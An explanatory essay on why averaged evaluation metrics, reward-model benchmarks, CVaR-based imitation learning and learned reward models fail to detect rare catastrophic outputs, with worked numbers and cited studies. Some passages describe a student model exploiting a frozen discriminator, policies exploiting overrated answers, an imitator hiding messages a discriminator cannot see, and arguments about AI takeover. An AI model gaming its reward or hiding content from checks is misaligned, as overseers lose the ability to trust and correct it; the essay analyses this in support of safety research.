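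### One fault in 10,000 images

Suppose a developer uses those settings to test a generator that makes one terrible image in 10,000. As in training, the sample can miss the rare fault entirely. The probability that the 10,000 generated images include no terrible ones is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 percent.

If one terrible image does appear, and it lies outside every real ball, precision falls by 0.0001. Random variation between samples is far larger, typically √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10,000), or about 0.0046, at a precision of 0.7. A sample of 50,000 would almost certainly include the fault, but precision would still fall by only 0.0001, against random variation of about 0.002. The developer would need about 21 million generated images to reduce this variation to the size of the effect.

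A comparison between two trained models also includes noise from training. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same diffusion model 25 times with different random seeds. Retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from one trained model did.

Density also falls by about 0.0001, and a single ordinary image can offset this drop by lying in ten balls instead of five. Expected coverage falls by less than 0.00001, because the terrible image is in no real ball and its only effect is to leave 9,999 images to cover the data instead of 10,000.

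Suppose the generator omits a kind of content that makes up 0.5 percent of the data, or about 50 images in the real sample. Even if the balls around those 50 images no longer contain any generated images, coverage falls by at most 0.005, which is roughly the random variation in a coverage score near 0.7.

For rarer content, even this small loss disappears. If a kind of image occurs once in 10,000, the real sample might contain only one example, so its five nearest neighbors are images of other kinds. Its ball therefore reaches into the common content, where generated images are as likely to be nearby as real ones. The image counts as covered about 97 percent of the time, even though the generator never produces that kind of image. The same can happen to any kind of content with five or fewer images in the real sample.

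### The choice of k, the embedding and outliers

A larger k makes every ball bigger, so it raises both precision and recall. A bad image that counts as unrealistic at k = 3 may lie inside a ball at k = 10 and count as realistic. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept the scores away from 0 and 1. Even at a fixed k, the scores can be hard to interpret. For two identical normal distributions in 64 dimensions, Naeem and colleagues obtained a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, where a reader would expect 1 for both.

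The embedding matters at least as much, because it determines which images count as neighbors. The standard embedding networks were trained to classify photographs. When Naeem and colleagues scored a GAN's handwritten digits, density was 0.047 with such a network and 0.491 with an untrained network with random weights. For generated recordings of spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 with the trained network and 0.653 with the random one.

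A fault that barely changes the embedding is a judging failure, because the metric counts the bad output as normal. This is probably a serious problem for text. A safe medical answer and a lethal one may differ by one drug name, and the embeddings of the whole answers could be nearly the same.

Naeem and colleagues list robustness to outliers among the necessary conditions for a useful metric. One of their tests adds a single distant point to the generated sample and checks that the scores stay nearly the same. This is reasonable for comparing two generators, since one corrupted image shouldn't decide which is better. But a rare bad output in a sample of 10,000 also looks like a single distant point, so a metric that passes the test is unsuitable for detecting such outputs.

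Later metrics are easier to interpret but have the same limit. In *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) capped each image's contribution at 1, so that very typical images can't make up for bad ones. They also calibrated the scores so that a sample with a fraction x of bad images gets 1 − x. A fault in one image out of 10,000 therefore lowers a perfect score by 0.0001, which is much smaller than the standard deviation of clipped density, which reached 0.0056 in their repeated tests with 50,000 images.

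Salvy and colleagues also removed trucks, a rare kind of image, from the generated set and reported that clipped coverage responded even when trucks made up 0.00125 percent of the real set. That figure can't be right, because it would be a quarter of one truck in a set of 20,000 images. The test went up to 0.125 percent, or 25 trucks.

### Sanity checks that the metrics fail

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested twelve metrics, six for bad outputs and six for omissions, on simple artificial distributions for which the right answer is known. For instance, one check drops nine of ten clusters, and another adds an outlier. Fourteen purpose checks tested whether a metric behaved broadly as intended, and 13 bounds checks tested whether it came close to 0 or 1 in extreme cases.

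| Metric | Purpose checks passed, of 14 | Bounds checks passed, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (nearest-neighbor) | 8 | 2 |
| Density | 8 | 8 |
| Recall (nearest-neighbor) | 5 | 4 |
| Coverage | 5 | 7 |

None of the twelve metrics that Räisä and colleagues tested passed more than nine purpose checks. They conclude that no current metric can establish whether a generator is good in absolute terms, and that even comparisons between generators need care. The values of all twelve metrics also changed with dataset size, many of them even at around 10,000 points.

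Every metric failed a check in which the real and generated data differed greatly in one dimension and not at all in many others. The metrics rely on distances across all dimensions together, so the many identical dimensions masked the difference. This bears directly on rare bad outputs, because an answer that is wrong only in the dose has much the same structure.

Räisä and colleagues tested metrics on artificial data, which are simpler than photographs. They argue that a metric that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complicated ones, where several difficulties occur at once, but accept that an imperfect metric can still be useful to someone who knows its flaws. Seven of their results changed when Salvy and colleagues reran the published code, because the random seeds were different. Salvy and colleagues' own clipped metrics did better than most but also failed the check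 with one differing dimension.

*GICDM* (2026) examines hubs, which are points that lie close to unusually many others in a high-dimensional space. A generated hub can fall inside the balls around many real points at once and inflate the coverage score. *CADMA* (2026) finds that recall-style metrics can also give high scores to generators that cover the data poorly.

### Average accuracy in reward-model benchmarks

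Benchmarks for reward models also report averages. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test that measures average accuracy on items with a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model is correct on an item if it scores the better answer higher.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains, including 450 on safety. Most items have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing on these gives 25 percent. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

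Among the leading reward models reported, the best safety score was 96.9 percent, or 14 errors in 450 prompts. The score does not distinguish trivial errors from lethal ones. One safety error lowers the overall score by 1/(6 × 450), or 0.037 percentage points. An error in the domain that tests precise instructions, such as a request to answer without the letter u, lowers it 2.8 times as much because that domain has only 160 prompts.

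Rare kinds of questions may be missing entirely. If a reward model misjudges a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 of what users ask, a random sample of 1,865 prompts has only a 17 percent chance of including an example. The safety items help because they are not chosen at random. But they mainly test whether a model should refuse a harmful request, and the lethal drug advice answers a request that nobody would refuse.

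Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between average accuracy on the benchmark and performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. Average accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy.

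Other studies agree that accuracy is a weak guide to what happens in RLHF:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a larger benchmark called PPE, found that among top reward models a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found RewardBench useful overall, but vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.
- *R-Align* (2026) trained policies with two reward models of comparable accuracy. Reward rose steadily in both runs, yet one policy kept improving and the other collapsed.
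- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), on individual users' preferences, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, the highest of the three benchmarks compared.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning moves the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, so an error that is rare in the benchmark can become common in the policy's answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to correct for this by weighting each ranking error by how much it reduces performance in training. The weighted scores usually predict the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still weakly. The weights don't take into account whether an answer is lethal.

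### What zero failures can establish

Suppose a test of n independent trials finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. The failure rate is therefore at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence.

| Test with no failures | Trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts in RewardBench 2 | 450 | 1 in 150 |
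| All of RewardBench 2 | 1,865 | 1 in 620 |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Sample of generated outputs | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| PPE | 18,593 | 1 in 6,200 |

A chatbot that gave no lethal answers in 10,000 could still give 300,000 in a billion. To bound the rate at one in a million, a developer would need three million answers without a lethal one, or a method such as importance sampling that makes rare outputs common during the test.

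The bound also holds only if the trials resemble actual use. A perfect benchmark score would be little evidence of how the reward model handles the strange answers that a policy may learn to write while training against it. The bound also depends on someone recognizing every failure, because a faulty judge can report zero failures in any number of trials.

### Where these metrics are useful

Precision, recall and their successors work best for comparing how models usually behave, provided the embedding, k and sample size stay the same. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two versions of StyleGAN with nearly equal FIDs. One made good faces with limited variety, and almost all of the other's faces were poor. Precision clearly separated the two. Coverage can show that a generator has dropped a tenth of its data, and average accuracy can rule out a reward model that is wrong about ordinary questions.

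The distances used to compute the scores may be more useful for finding rare faults than the scores themselves. The isolated images that Naeem and colleagues set aside were visibly worse than the rest, so a developer can sort a sample by how isolated each image is and look at the most isolated first. This can reveal a terrible image that changed precision by only 0.0001, as long as the sample contains it and the embedding separates it from the rest.

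## Simulated robots trained to imitate an expert

Rare bad outputs are easier to study in simulated robots than in images or text, because the simulator can score how well each attempt went. The score is high if the robot keeps walking and low if it soon falls over. Researchers can train the robot on an expert's recorded behavior without using the score, then use it to compare the robot's worst attempts with the expert's.

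The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioral cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. A small error can take the robot into a situation the expert never faced, where the policy has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), Ho and Ermon (2016) instead proposed training on the policy's own behavior, with a discriminator as the critic.

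### How GAIL works

At each moment the robot is in a state s, such as the positions and speeds of its joints, and the policy π chooses an action a, such as the forces on those joints. A complete run is a trajectory. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy controls the robot for several runs, which produce a set of state-action pairs.
2. The discriminator D takes one pair at a time and gives it a number between 0 and 1. Its training raises the average of log D(s, a) over the policy's pairs plus the average of log(1 − D(s, a)) over the expert's pairs. A high D therefore means that a pair looks like the policy's work, the reverse of the usual convention for images.
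3. Each pair in the policy's runs gets the cost log D(s, a). The algorithm adds up the costs from each action to the end of the run, with later costs discounted, and makes actions with low totals more likely. It limits how far the policy can move in one update.

With an ideal discriminator, these steps minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is

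ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s),

where γ is the discount factor and s_t is the state at time t. It records how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting earlier moments more.

With an ideal discriminator D, GAIL gives the worst possible action a cost only 0.69 higher than that of a perfectly imitated one. When the policy and the expert take an action equally often, D is 1/2 and the cost is log(1/2), or about −0.69. When the expert never takes the action, D is 1 and the cost is 0. The policy has a stronger incentive to avoid a fall that ends the run, because it also loses the negative costs of all the later steps, but a brief collision that doesn't end the run carries no such added penalty.

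Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a simulated humanoid walk. On most of the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it matched the expert. But they averaged performance across runs, which can hide a few very bad ones.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Two measures from finance describe the bad end of a distribution. Let Z be the cost of a run and α a confidence level, such as 0.9. The value at risk is

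VaR_α(Z) = min {z : P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α},

the lowest threshold that the cost stays within at least a fraction α of the time. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is

CVaR_α(Z) = min_ν { ν + E[max(Z − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) }.

This is the average cost over the worst 1 − α fraction of cases. For costs that vary continuously, it equals E[Z | Z ≥ VaR_α(Z)]. The form with a minimum is useful because an algorithm can adjust ν by gradient descent while it trains the policy.

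Suppose a robot makes 50 runs. Forty-five have a cost of 10, four have a cost of 20 and one has a cost of 120. The mean is 13 and the value at risk at level 0.9 is 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at that level is the average cost of the five worst runs, (4 × 20 + 120)/5 = 40. If the worst run had a cost of 1,020 instead, the mean would be 31 and CVaR would be 220, but the value at risk would still be 10 because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst runs are.

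In this example the mean rose by 18 and CVaR by 180, because each run in the worst tenth counts ten times as much in CVaR as in the mean. This extra weight makes averaging less likely to hide rare failures, but it can still hide them. The chatbot's ordinary answers score 1, and its lethal answers, one in a million, score −100. Getting rid of the lethal answers would raise the average over the worst tenth by about 0.001, the same as a slight improvement in style that adds 0.001 to every answer. A developer could look at only the worst millionth of answers, but would need about a million samples to get one answer in that group.

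### The worst runs of imitators

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, compared the worst runs of GAIL policies with those of the experts on five tasks. They then added CVaR to GAIL's objective and called the result risk-averse imitation learning (RAIL). The table gives CVaR at level 0.9, estimated from 50 trajectories per policy. Lower costs are better, and most are negative because the simulator rewards progress.

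| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

GAIL had a worse CVaR than the expert on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, Walker, GAIL's worst runs were better than the expert's. The Walker expert had a value at risk of −5,403, so its worst runs were far worse than its typical ones. Imitating such an expert exactly would copy its bad runs too.

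CVaR can be high because a few runs go very badly or because every run is slightly worse. Santara and colleagues plotted a histogram of 250 GAIL runs on Reacher and found no heavy tail, although GAIL's CVaR was about twice the expert's. On Hopper and Humanoid, similar histograms showed heavier tails for GAIL than for the expert.

Even there, the failures were not rare. GAIL's value at risk on Humanoid was −2,641, against −9,840 for the expert, so at least one run in ten had a cost of −2,641 or more. A batch of 50 runs would almost always include such a failure, so a lack of sampled failures was probably not the problem. Either the discriminator scored the failed runs too favorably or their costs had too little influence.

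The estimates are also very uncertain, because the worst 10 percent of 50 runs is only five runs. If a complete Humanoid run has a cost of about −10,000 and an immediate fall has a cost of about 0, one more fall among the five changes CVaR by about 2,000. The difference of 49 between RAIL and the expert is therefore too small to be meaningful, and about two falls could account for the gap of more than 3,300 between GAIL and RAIL. RAIL did beat GAIL on all five tasks, which is better evidence than the result on any single task. However, the researchers tuned the weight on the CVaR term for each task, which may have favored RAIL.

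RAIL can also miss dangerous runs, however many it samples. It picks out the worst tenth using the discriminator's costs, since the true cost is unavailable during training. If the discriminator scores a dangerous run as typical of the expert, that run may fall outside the worst tenth and get no extra weight. The extra weight can keep rare high costs from being averaged away, but it can't correct the discriminator's scoring errors.

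### Matching the expert's tail as well as its average

RAIL compares the policy's tail with the expert's average. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argued that it should be compared with the expert's tail. Their goal is to minimize the policy's average cost subject to

CVaR(policy) ≤ CVaR(expert).

The true cost function is unknown, so a discriminator is trained to find the cost function under which the policy does worst relative to the expert. The comparison uses a weighted sum of the mean cost and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst cases. The policy is then trained to do better under that cost function. If it did no worse than the expert under every cost function, it would also do no worse under the true one.

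Ordinary GAIL gives no such assurance unless the match is exact. An occupancy measure determines the policy that produced it, so an exact match would also reproduce the tail. But Lacotte and colleagues prove that if two occupancy measures are only within a Wasserstein distance δ of each other, the difference in CVaR over the worst fraction q of runs can be at least δ/q. For example, if a policy matches the expert in nine runs out of ten and scores 100 points worse in its worst tenth, the averages differ by 10 but the CVaRs over that tenth differ by 100. For the worst millionth of runs, the difference could be a million times δ.

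Their theorems explain what the new objective compares and why ordinary GAIL is insufficient, but do not bound the tail of a policy that training actually produces. In their experiments, the constraint usually failed. They ran each algorithm with ten random seeds and averaged over the last 100 policies in each run, using 300 trajectories per policy on the first two tasks. The tail here is the worst 30 percent of runs, and the ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals:

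| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

Risk-sensitive GAIL had the best average tail performance of the three methods on every task, but its interval overlapped RAIL's on every task except CartPole. None of the averages reached the expert's CVaR. The ten best policies did slightly better than the expert on Hopper and Walker, but the researchers chose those ten by the same measure they were reporting, which inflates the result.

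They did not find the poor tails that Santara and colleagues had reported, despite using what appeared to be the same GAIL code. This did not surprise them, because the original tasks are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy's own choices. They added noise to the tasks for their own tests. They also thought one of RAIL's published gradients was wrong, because it was a single number, and corrected it before the comparison.

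The two studies give moderate evidence that putting extra weight on the tail improves fairly common bad runs, but neither tested failures anywhere near as rare as one in a million. Failures that rare would be much harder to address, because only runs in the tail help to estimate CVaR. Even for the worst 30 percent, Lacotte and colleagues used 100 expert trajectories and noted that algorithms of this kind need more samples than ordinary ones.

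### Whether a good enough imitator would be safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that imitation could be a safe way to train very capable AI. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that took control and then allowed extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human and easy to distinguish from one. They argue that a sufficiently advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well, so it would very likely not do this.

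This argument gives a useful bound if the imitation is close enough. If the total variation distance between the imitator's behavior and a human's in one session is at most ε, then anything that humans never do has a probability of at most ε in the imitator's session. Unlike a list of prohibited acts, the bound covers disasters that nobody thought to test for.

The difficulty is that ε can be very small. Even if an act is obviously inhuman when it happens, its absence from a large sample of sessions is weak evidence that the imitator won't do it. If an imitator does something catastrophic in one session out of a million, a comparison of 10,000 sessions has only a 1 percent chance of including the event. Supervised learning, which Cohen and Hutter have in mind, also does little to discourage such an error directly, because the error raises the loss by only about ε.

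Their conclusion still seems more plausible for a takeover than for lethal medical advice. Lethal advice takes only one mistake, but taking control of humanity would require a long series of unusual actions, which occasional unrelated mistakes are very unlikely to produce. The argument is weaker if one unusual situation can set off a whole series of harmful actions. The series may then be only as rare as the situation, and that rarity would not make it less likely to succeed once it begins.

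Cohen and Hutter discuss a version of this worry from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A powerful predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings outside our world produce its data and will insert a few well-timed mistakes to gain influence here. The predictor might then reproduce those mistakes. Cohen and Hutter reply that a simpler explanation without the beings always fits the same data, and that a good predictor would give it more weight. If they are right, there is less reason to expect well-timed mistakes, but a discriminator would be no better at catching any that did occur.

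A discriminator can also miss differences that occur in every output. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor gives an example in *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on Arbital, a former online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment. Humans produce photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs with hidden messages in them. A discriminator that can't find the messages can't tell the two apart. By contrast, if humans always solve Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't, a discriminator can easily check each answer and detect the difference. The imitator's safety therefore depends on whether harmful differences are easy to detect, like an incorrect Sudoku, or hard to detect, like a hidden message. Advice to take a lethal combination of drugs could be either, depending on whether the discriminator can recognize the interaction between them.

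The same page suggests scoring the imitator by the probability it gives to the human's actual answer. This would penalize an imitator that hid messages in every picture, because it would give ordinary photographs too little probability. But an imitator that hid them in one picture in a million would lose only about a millionth in log-probability.

Another problem arises when the imitator cannot do everything the human can. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano says the appeal of an AI that copies humans is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do," then gives a case where this goes wrong. A human stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time, but the pile collapses in the other 5 percent. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds, and it can make the pile collapse just as the human does.

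The robot imitates the human most closely by failing every time, because the human fails in 5 percent of cases and never stacks the blocks slowly. The KL divergence from robot to human is ln(1/0.05), or about 3, for a robot that always fails, and infinite for one that always stacks slowly. A perfect discriminator would therefore encourage the robot to fail every time, even though the trainer wants it to stack the blocks slowly.

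### A penalty that names the catastrophe

If imitation gives too little weight to a particular disaster, a developer can add a penalty for it. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated driving at Waymo, the driverless-car company. They trained on more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second segments. They combined behavioral cloning with reinforcement learning on two simple rewards, one for avoiding collisions and one for staying on the road.

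The collision reward is

R = min(d − 1, 0),

where d is the distance in meters to the nearest other vehicle. It is zero when the gap is at least a meter and falls to −1 at contact. The reward for staying on the road works in a similar way, starting a meter before the edge and falling to −2 a meter beyond it. The policy is therefore corrected for near misses, which happen much more often than collisions. When the researchers replaced these rewards with a penalty of −1 that applied only after a collision or a departure from the road, the policy failed more often.

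They also trained more often on dangerous situations. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to cause a collision or near miss, and training on the hardest 10 percent gave the best results. The table compares four methods trained this way. A failure is any segment with a collision or a departure from the road, and route progress is the distance driven relative to the human expert. The adversarial method is related to GAIL but also uses gradients from the simulator.

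| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, general test set | Route progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Adversarial imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus explicit penalties | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The penalties reduced failures in the hardest segments by 38 percent compared with adversarial imitation. On the general test set, however, the method with penalties failed slightly more often and made less progress. The increase in failures is uncertain because it is about as large as the differences between the three training runs behind each figure, but the loss of progress is much clearer.

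Lu and colleagues examined failures in a sample of 80 difficult scenarios. Cars trained with adversarial imitation clipped another object 16 times and left the road 8 times, while those trained using the method with penalties clipped an object 8 times and left the road twice. The researchers suggest that adversarial imitation is insensitive to a small collision during otherwise realistic driving. If so, the discriminator fails to penalize the collision because a car that drives normally but scrapes a parked vehicle looks almost entirely like an expert.

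The method with penalties had new faults. It caused 7 collisions by entering another lane or merging badly, while adversarial imitation caused none. The rewards did not cover traffic rules. Other vehicles also hit it 15 times after it left the recorded route, compared with 6 times for adversarial imitation. Some of these collisions happened because other vehicles in the simulator repeat their recorded movements and cannot brake or swerve.

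Penalizing a catastrophe directly is probably the most reliable remedy when a developer can measure it. The collision reward doesn't depend on a discriminator's output, and it applies even to kinds of crashes that nobody has recorded. But the remaining failure rates are high enough that more training or other protection would be needed. At 2.81 percent of ten-second segments, the simulated car would fail about once every six minutes. Most kinds of harmful text also can't be measured as simply as distance, so language-model developers still need a learned critic.

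### Discriminators as rewards for language models

Since late 2025, several research groups have used GAIL's basic idea to train language models to imitate answers from experts or stronger models, with a discriminator's score as the reward. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* calls its version generative adversarial distillation, or GAD.

One of its experiments shows why the discriminator has to keep learning. Microsoft researchers trained a discriminator on a student model's answers, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers to similar prompts averaged about 330. A discriminator that trained alongside the student showed no sign of being exploited over thousands of steps.

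This is good evidence that continued training corrects common faults. Once most answers are far too long, every discriminator batch contains examples of the fault. But a fault that appears in one answer in a million gives the discriminator almost nothing to learn from, even if its training continues.

What the discriminator learns also depends on the labels. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labeling all expert text good and all policy text bad teaches the discriminator to recognize style instead of sound reasoning. The medical chatbot's lethal answer would score well with such a discriminator if it was written like a doctor's. The paper proposes labeling the policy's reasoning good when its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad otherwise. It also adds errors to expert reasoning and labels the corrupted versions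 bad.

The corrupted examples could help with rare faults, because the critic can learn about an error before the policy makes it. How useful they are depends on whether someone thinks to create the right kind of error. The reasoning can also contain mistakes even when the final answers agree, as the paper acknowledges.

Other projects change what the critic does or what it is responsible for:

- *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains both the policy and the critic to reason, and has the critic compare the policy's answers with an expert's.
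- *Right in the Right Way* (2026) keeps an automatic check of whether an answer is correct and adds a discriminator for the qualities that this check leaves out.

In the second design, the automatic check can catch some errors without relying on the discriminator. This resembles the collision penalty, but it works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

The two GAD studies did not measure rare failures. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports average scores from GPT-4o on 1,332 test prompts and human preferences between pairs of answers, neither of which shows how bad the worst answers were. A 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 on the main test, against 51.7 for its teacher, and human judges usually preferred GAD's answers to those of the other trained models.

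To address failures that disappear from the discriminator's training, Ma and colleagues at Meta stored earlier comparisons. This raised average scores by 1 to 2 percentage points over GAD, as scored by three judge models. But the stored comparisons cover only about 16 of the 748 training steps in the main run. A fault that the student shows less than once in about 16 steps will usually be missing from both the store and the latest answers.

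A single disastrous answer would barely change their average scores. The judge rates the student's answer and a reference answer, and the score is the student's rating divided by the sum of the two. If one answer in the main test of 479 prompts got a rating of 1 against 9 for the reference, its score would be 10 percent instead of about 50, and the average would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points.

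*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), a later study of the same kind of training, warns that better distillation can also transfer a teacher's undesirable behavior, and lists unsafe advice among the possible misuses. It calls for stronger safety evaluation as the method improves. To catch rare failures, that evaluation would have to sample answers differently from the usual one. Ma and colleagues tested their students with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Under greedy decoding, a chatbot that gives a lethal answer to a question about two drugs in one of every hundred samples could give the same safe answer every time.

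## Reward models that misjudge what their training data lack

Unlike a discriminator, a reward model usually learns from a fixed set of human comparisons and then stays unchanged while the policy trains. If a kind of answer is missing from those comparisons, the reward model scores it by its resemblance to other answers, and the score can be badly wrong.

### Fitting a reward model to pairs of answers

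Most reward models for chatbots rely on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer a to a prompt has a true reward R(a), and that a labeler prefers a to b with probability

exp R(a) / (exp R(a) + exp R(b)) = σ(R(a) − R(b)).

R is unknown, so the reward model is trained to give scores r that make the labelers' recorded choices as probable as possible. This gives the loss used for InstructGPT, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, gradient descent pushes d upward with a strength of 1 − σ(d), the probability the reward model gave to the choice the labeler did not make. The strength is only 0.007 when d is already 5, but 0.993 when the reward model has the pair backward and d is −5.

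The loss corrects a wrong score strongly, but only when a training pair contains the answer. The score of an answer that appears in no pair doesn't affect the loss, so any score for that answer fits the data equally well.

Even if labelers saw the chatbot's lethal drug advice as often as it occurs, scoring it wrongly would barely raise the reward model's average loss. Suppose the true reward for a safe answer is 5 higher than for a lethal one, so that labelers prefer the safe answer 99.3 percent of the time, but the model scores the lethal answer 5 higher. This mistake adds about 4.9 to the expected loss on a pair with one answer of each kind. If one answer in a million is lethal, about two pairs in a million include one, and the average loss rises by only 0.00001. Fitting ordinary pairs slightly better, enough to lower the average loss by 0.001, would have a hundred times as large an effect.

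Reward models trained on ordinary preference pairs can still improve considerably. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. In 26 percent of the pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. Some of the labels may be wrong, because a separate language model also tended to disagree with the human choice on those pairs.

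An error that occurs in a quarter of all pairs is common, so this result provides little evidence about rare errors. In the same study, harmless text scored 2.09 points higher on average than harmful text, with other features held constant. A reward model can prefer harmless text on average and still overrate one unusual kind of harmful answer.

### When a low error still permits a bad policy

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its average error on test data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) asked when a low average error guarantees a good policy.

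They measure a policy by its regret,

(J_best − J) / (J_best − J_worst),

where J is the policy's average true reward, and J_best and J_worst are the highest and lowest averages that any policy can reach. The best policy has a regret of 0 and the worst a regret of 1. The reward model's error is the average of |r − R| over the data distribution D, divided by the range of the true reward. For an error limit ε and a regret limit L, they call D safe if no reward model with an error of ε or less has an optimal policy with a regret of L or more.

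Suppose there are two possible answers, a safe one with a true reward of 1 and a lethal one with a true reward of 0, and one answer in a million in D is lethal. A reward model that correctly scores the safe answer at 1 but scores the lethal answer at 1.1 has an average error of 1.1 in a million. The policy that maximizes the model's score always gives the lethal answer and has a regret of 1.

A reward model can rank the lethal answer first only if its errors on the two answers add up to at least 1. These errors raise its average error on D least when they fall entirely on the lethal answer, which D almost never contains. Ruling out this ranking therefore requires an average error below one in a million. A test on 10,000 answers from D would almost certainly include no lethal answer, so a model that errs only on that answer would show no error.

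For the general case, Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if every action in every situation has some probability in D and

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest probability in D) × L,

where γ is the discount factor. In the two-answer case the terms with γ and the ranges cancel, which leaves 0.7 in a million for L = 1. A sufficiently low error does therefore guarantee a good policy. But the limit shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer, and language models can produce extremely rare ones. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 8 in 10^31. No test could confirm an error that small.

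In practice, though, a developer accepts some fixed error. D is then unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and everything that policy does has a total probability below ε in D. This is because a reward model can score that policy's behavior too high, match the true reward everywhere else, and stay within the error limit.

Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose the developer accepts an error of 1 percent and harmful answers come in 100 styles that don't overlap, such as different languages. Whatever data the developer collects, at least one style must make up 1 percent of it or less, so a reward model could misjudge every answer in that style and stay within the accepted error. Fluri and colleagues give the example of harmful answers with a cat emoji in place of every space.

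They also derive an exact test for safety when training has no KL penalty, a set of linear inequalities that D must satisfy. Writing down the inequalities requires knowing the true reward, so the test works only in toy problems.

### Adding a KL penalty

Fluri and colleagues prove that the KL penalty in RLHF does not always prevent this failure. If every prompt has some bad answer that the original model gives rarely enough, comparisons of the original model's own answers are unsafe even with the penalty.

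In the two-answer chatbot, the best policy under the penalty weights each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), so a lethal answer that starts at one in a million can become as common as the safe one. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the reward model only has to score the lethal answer 0.02 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.28, higher than the safe one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means the reward model predicts labelers would choose the lethal answer 57 percent of the time, which is not an extreme mistake.

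Making the lethal answer rarer in the original model helps less than one would expect. If its probability were one in a billion, the reward model would have to score it 0.41 higher instead of 0.28. The required error grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the penalty for a given error in the reward model's training shrinks in direct proportion to the answer's probability.

These theorems assume that training finds the best policy for the reward model, and rarity makes that harder. With exact gradients, the 1/t law also slows the rise of a rare answer that the reward model overrates. In the units used earlier, such an answer would need 999,900 steps to rise from one in a million to one in 100. Training on samples is less predictable. If an algorithm like DeepSeek's draws the lethal answer once in a group of 16, and the reward model scores it above 15 equal answers, its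 adjusted score is about +3.9, and one update could raise its probability a lot. Rarity therefore protects against an overrated answer until training first draws it.

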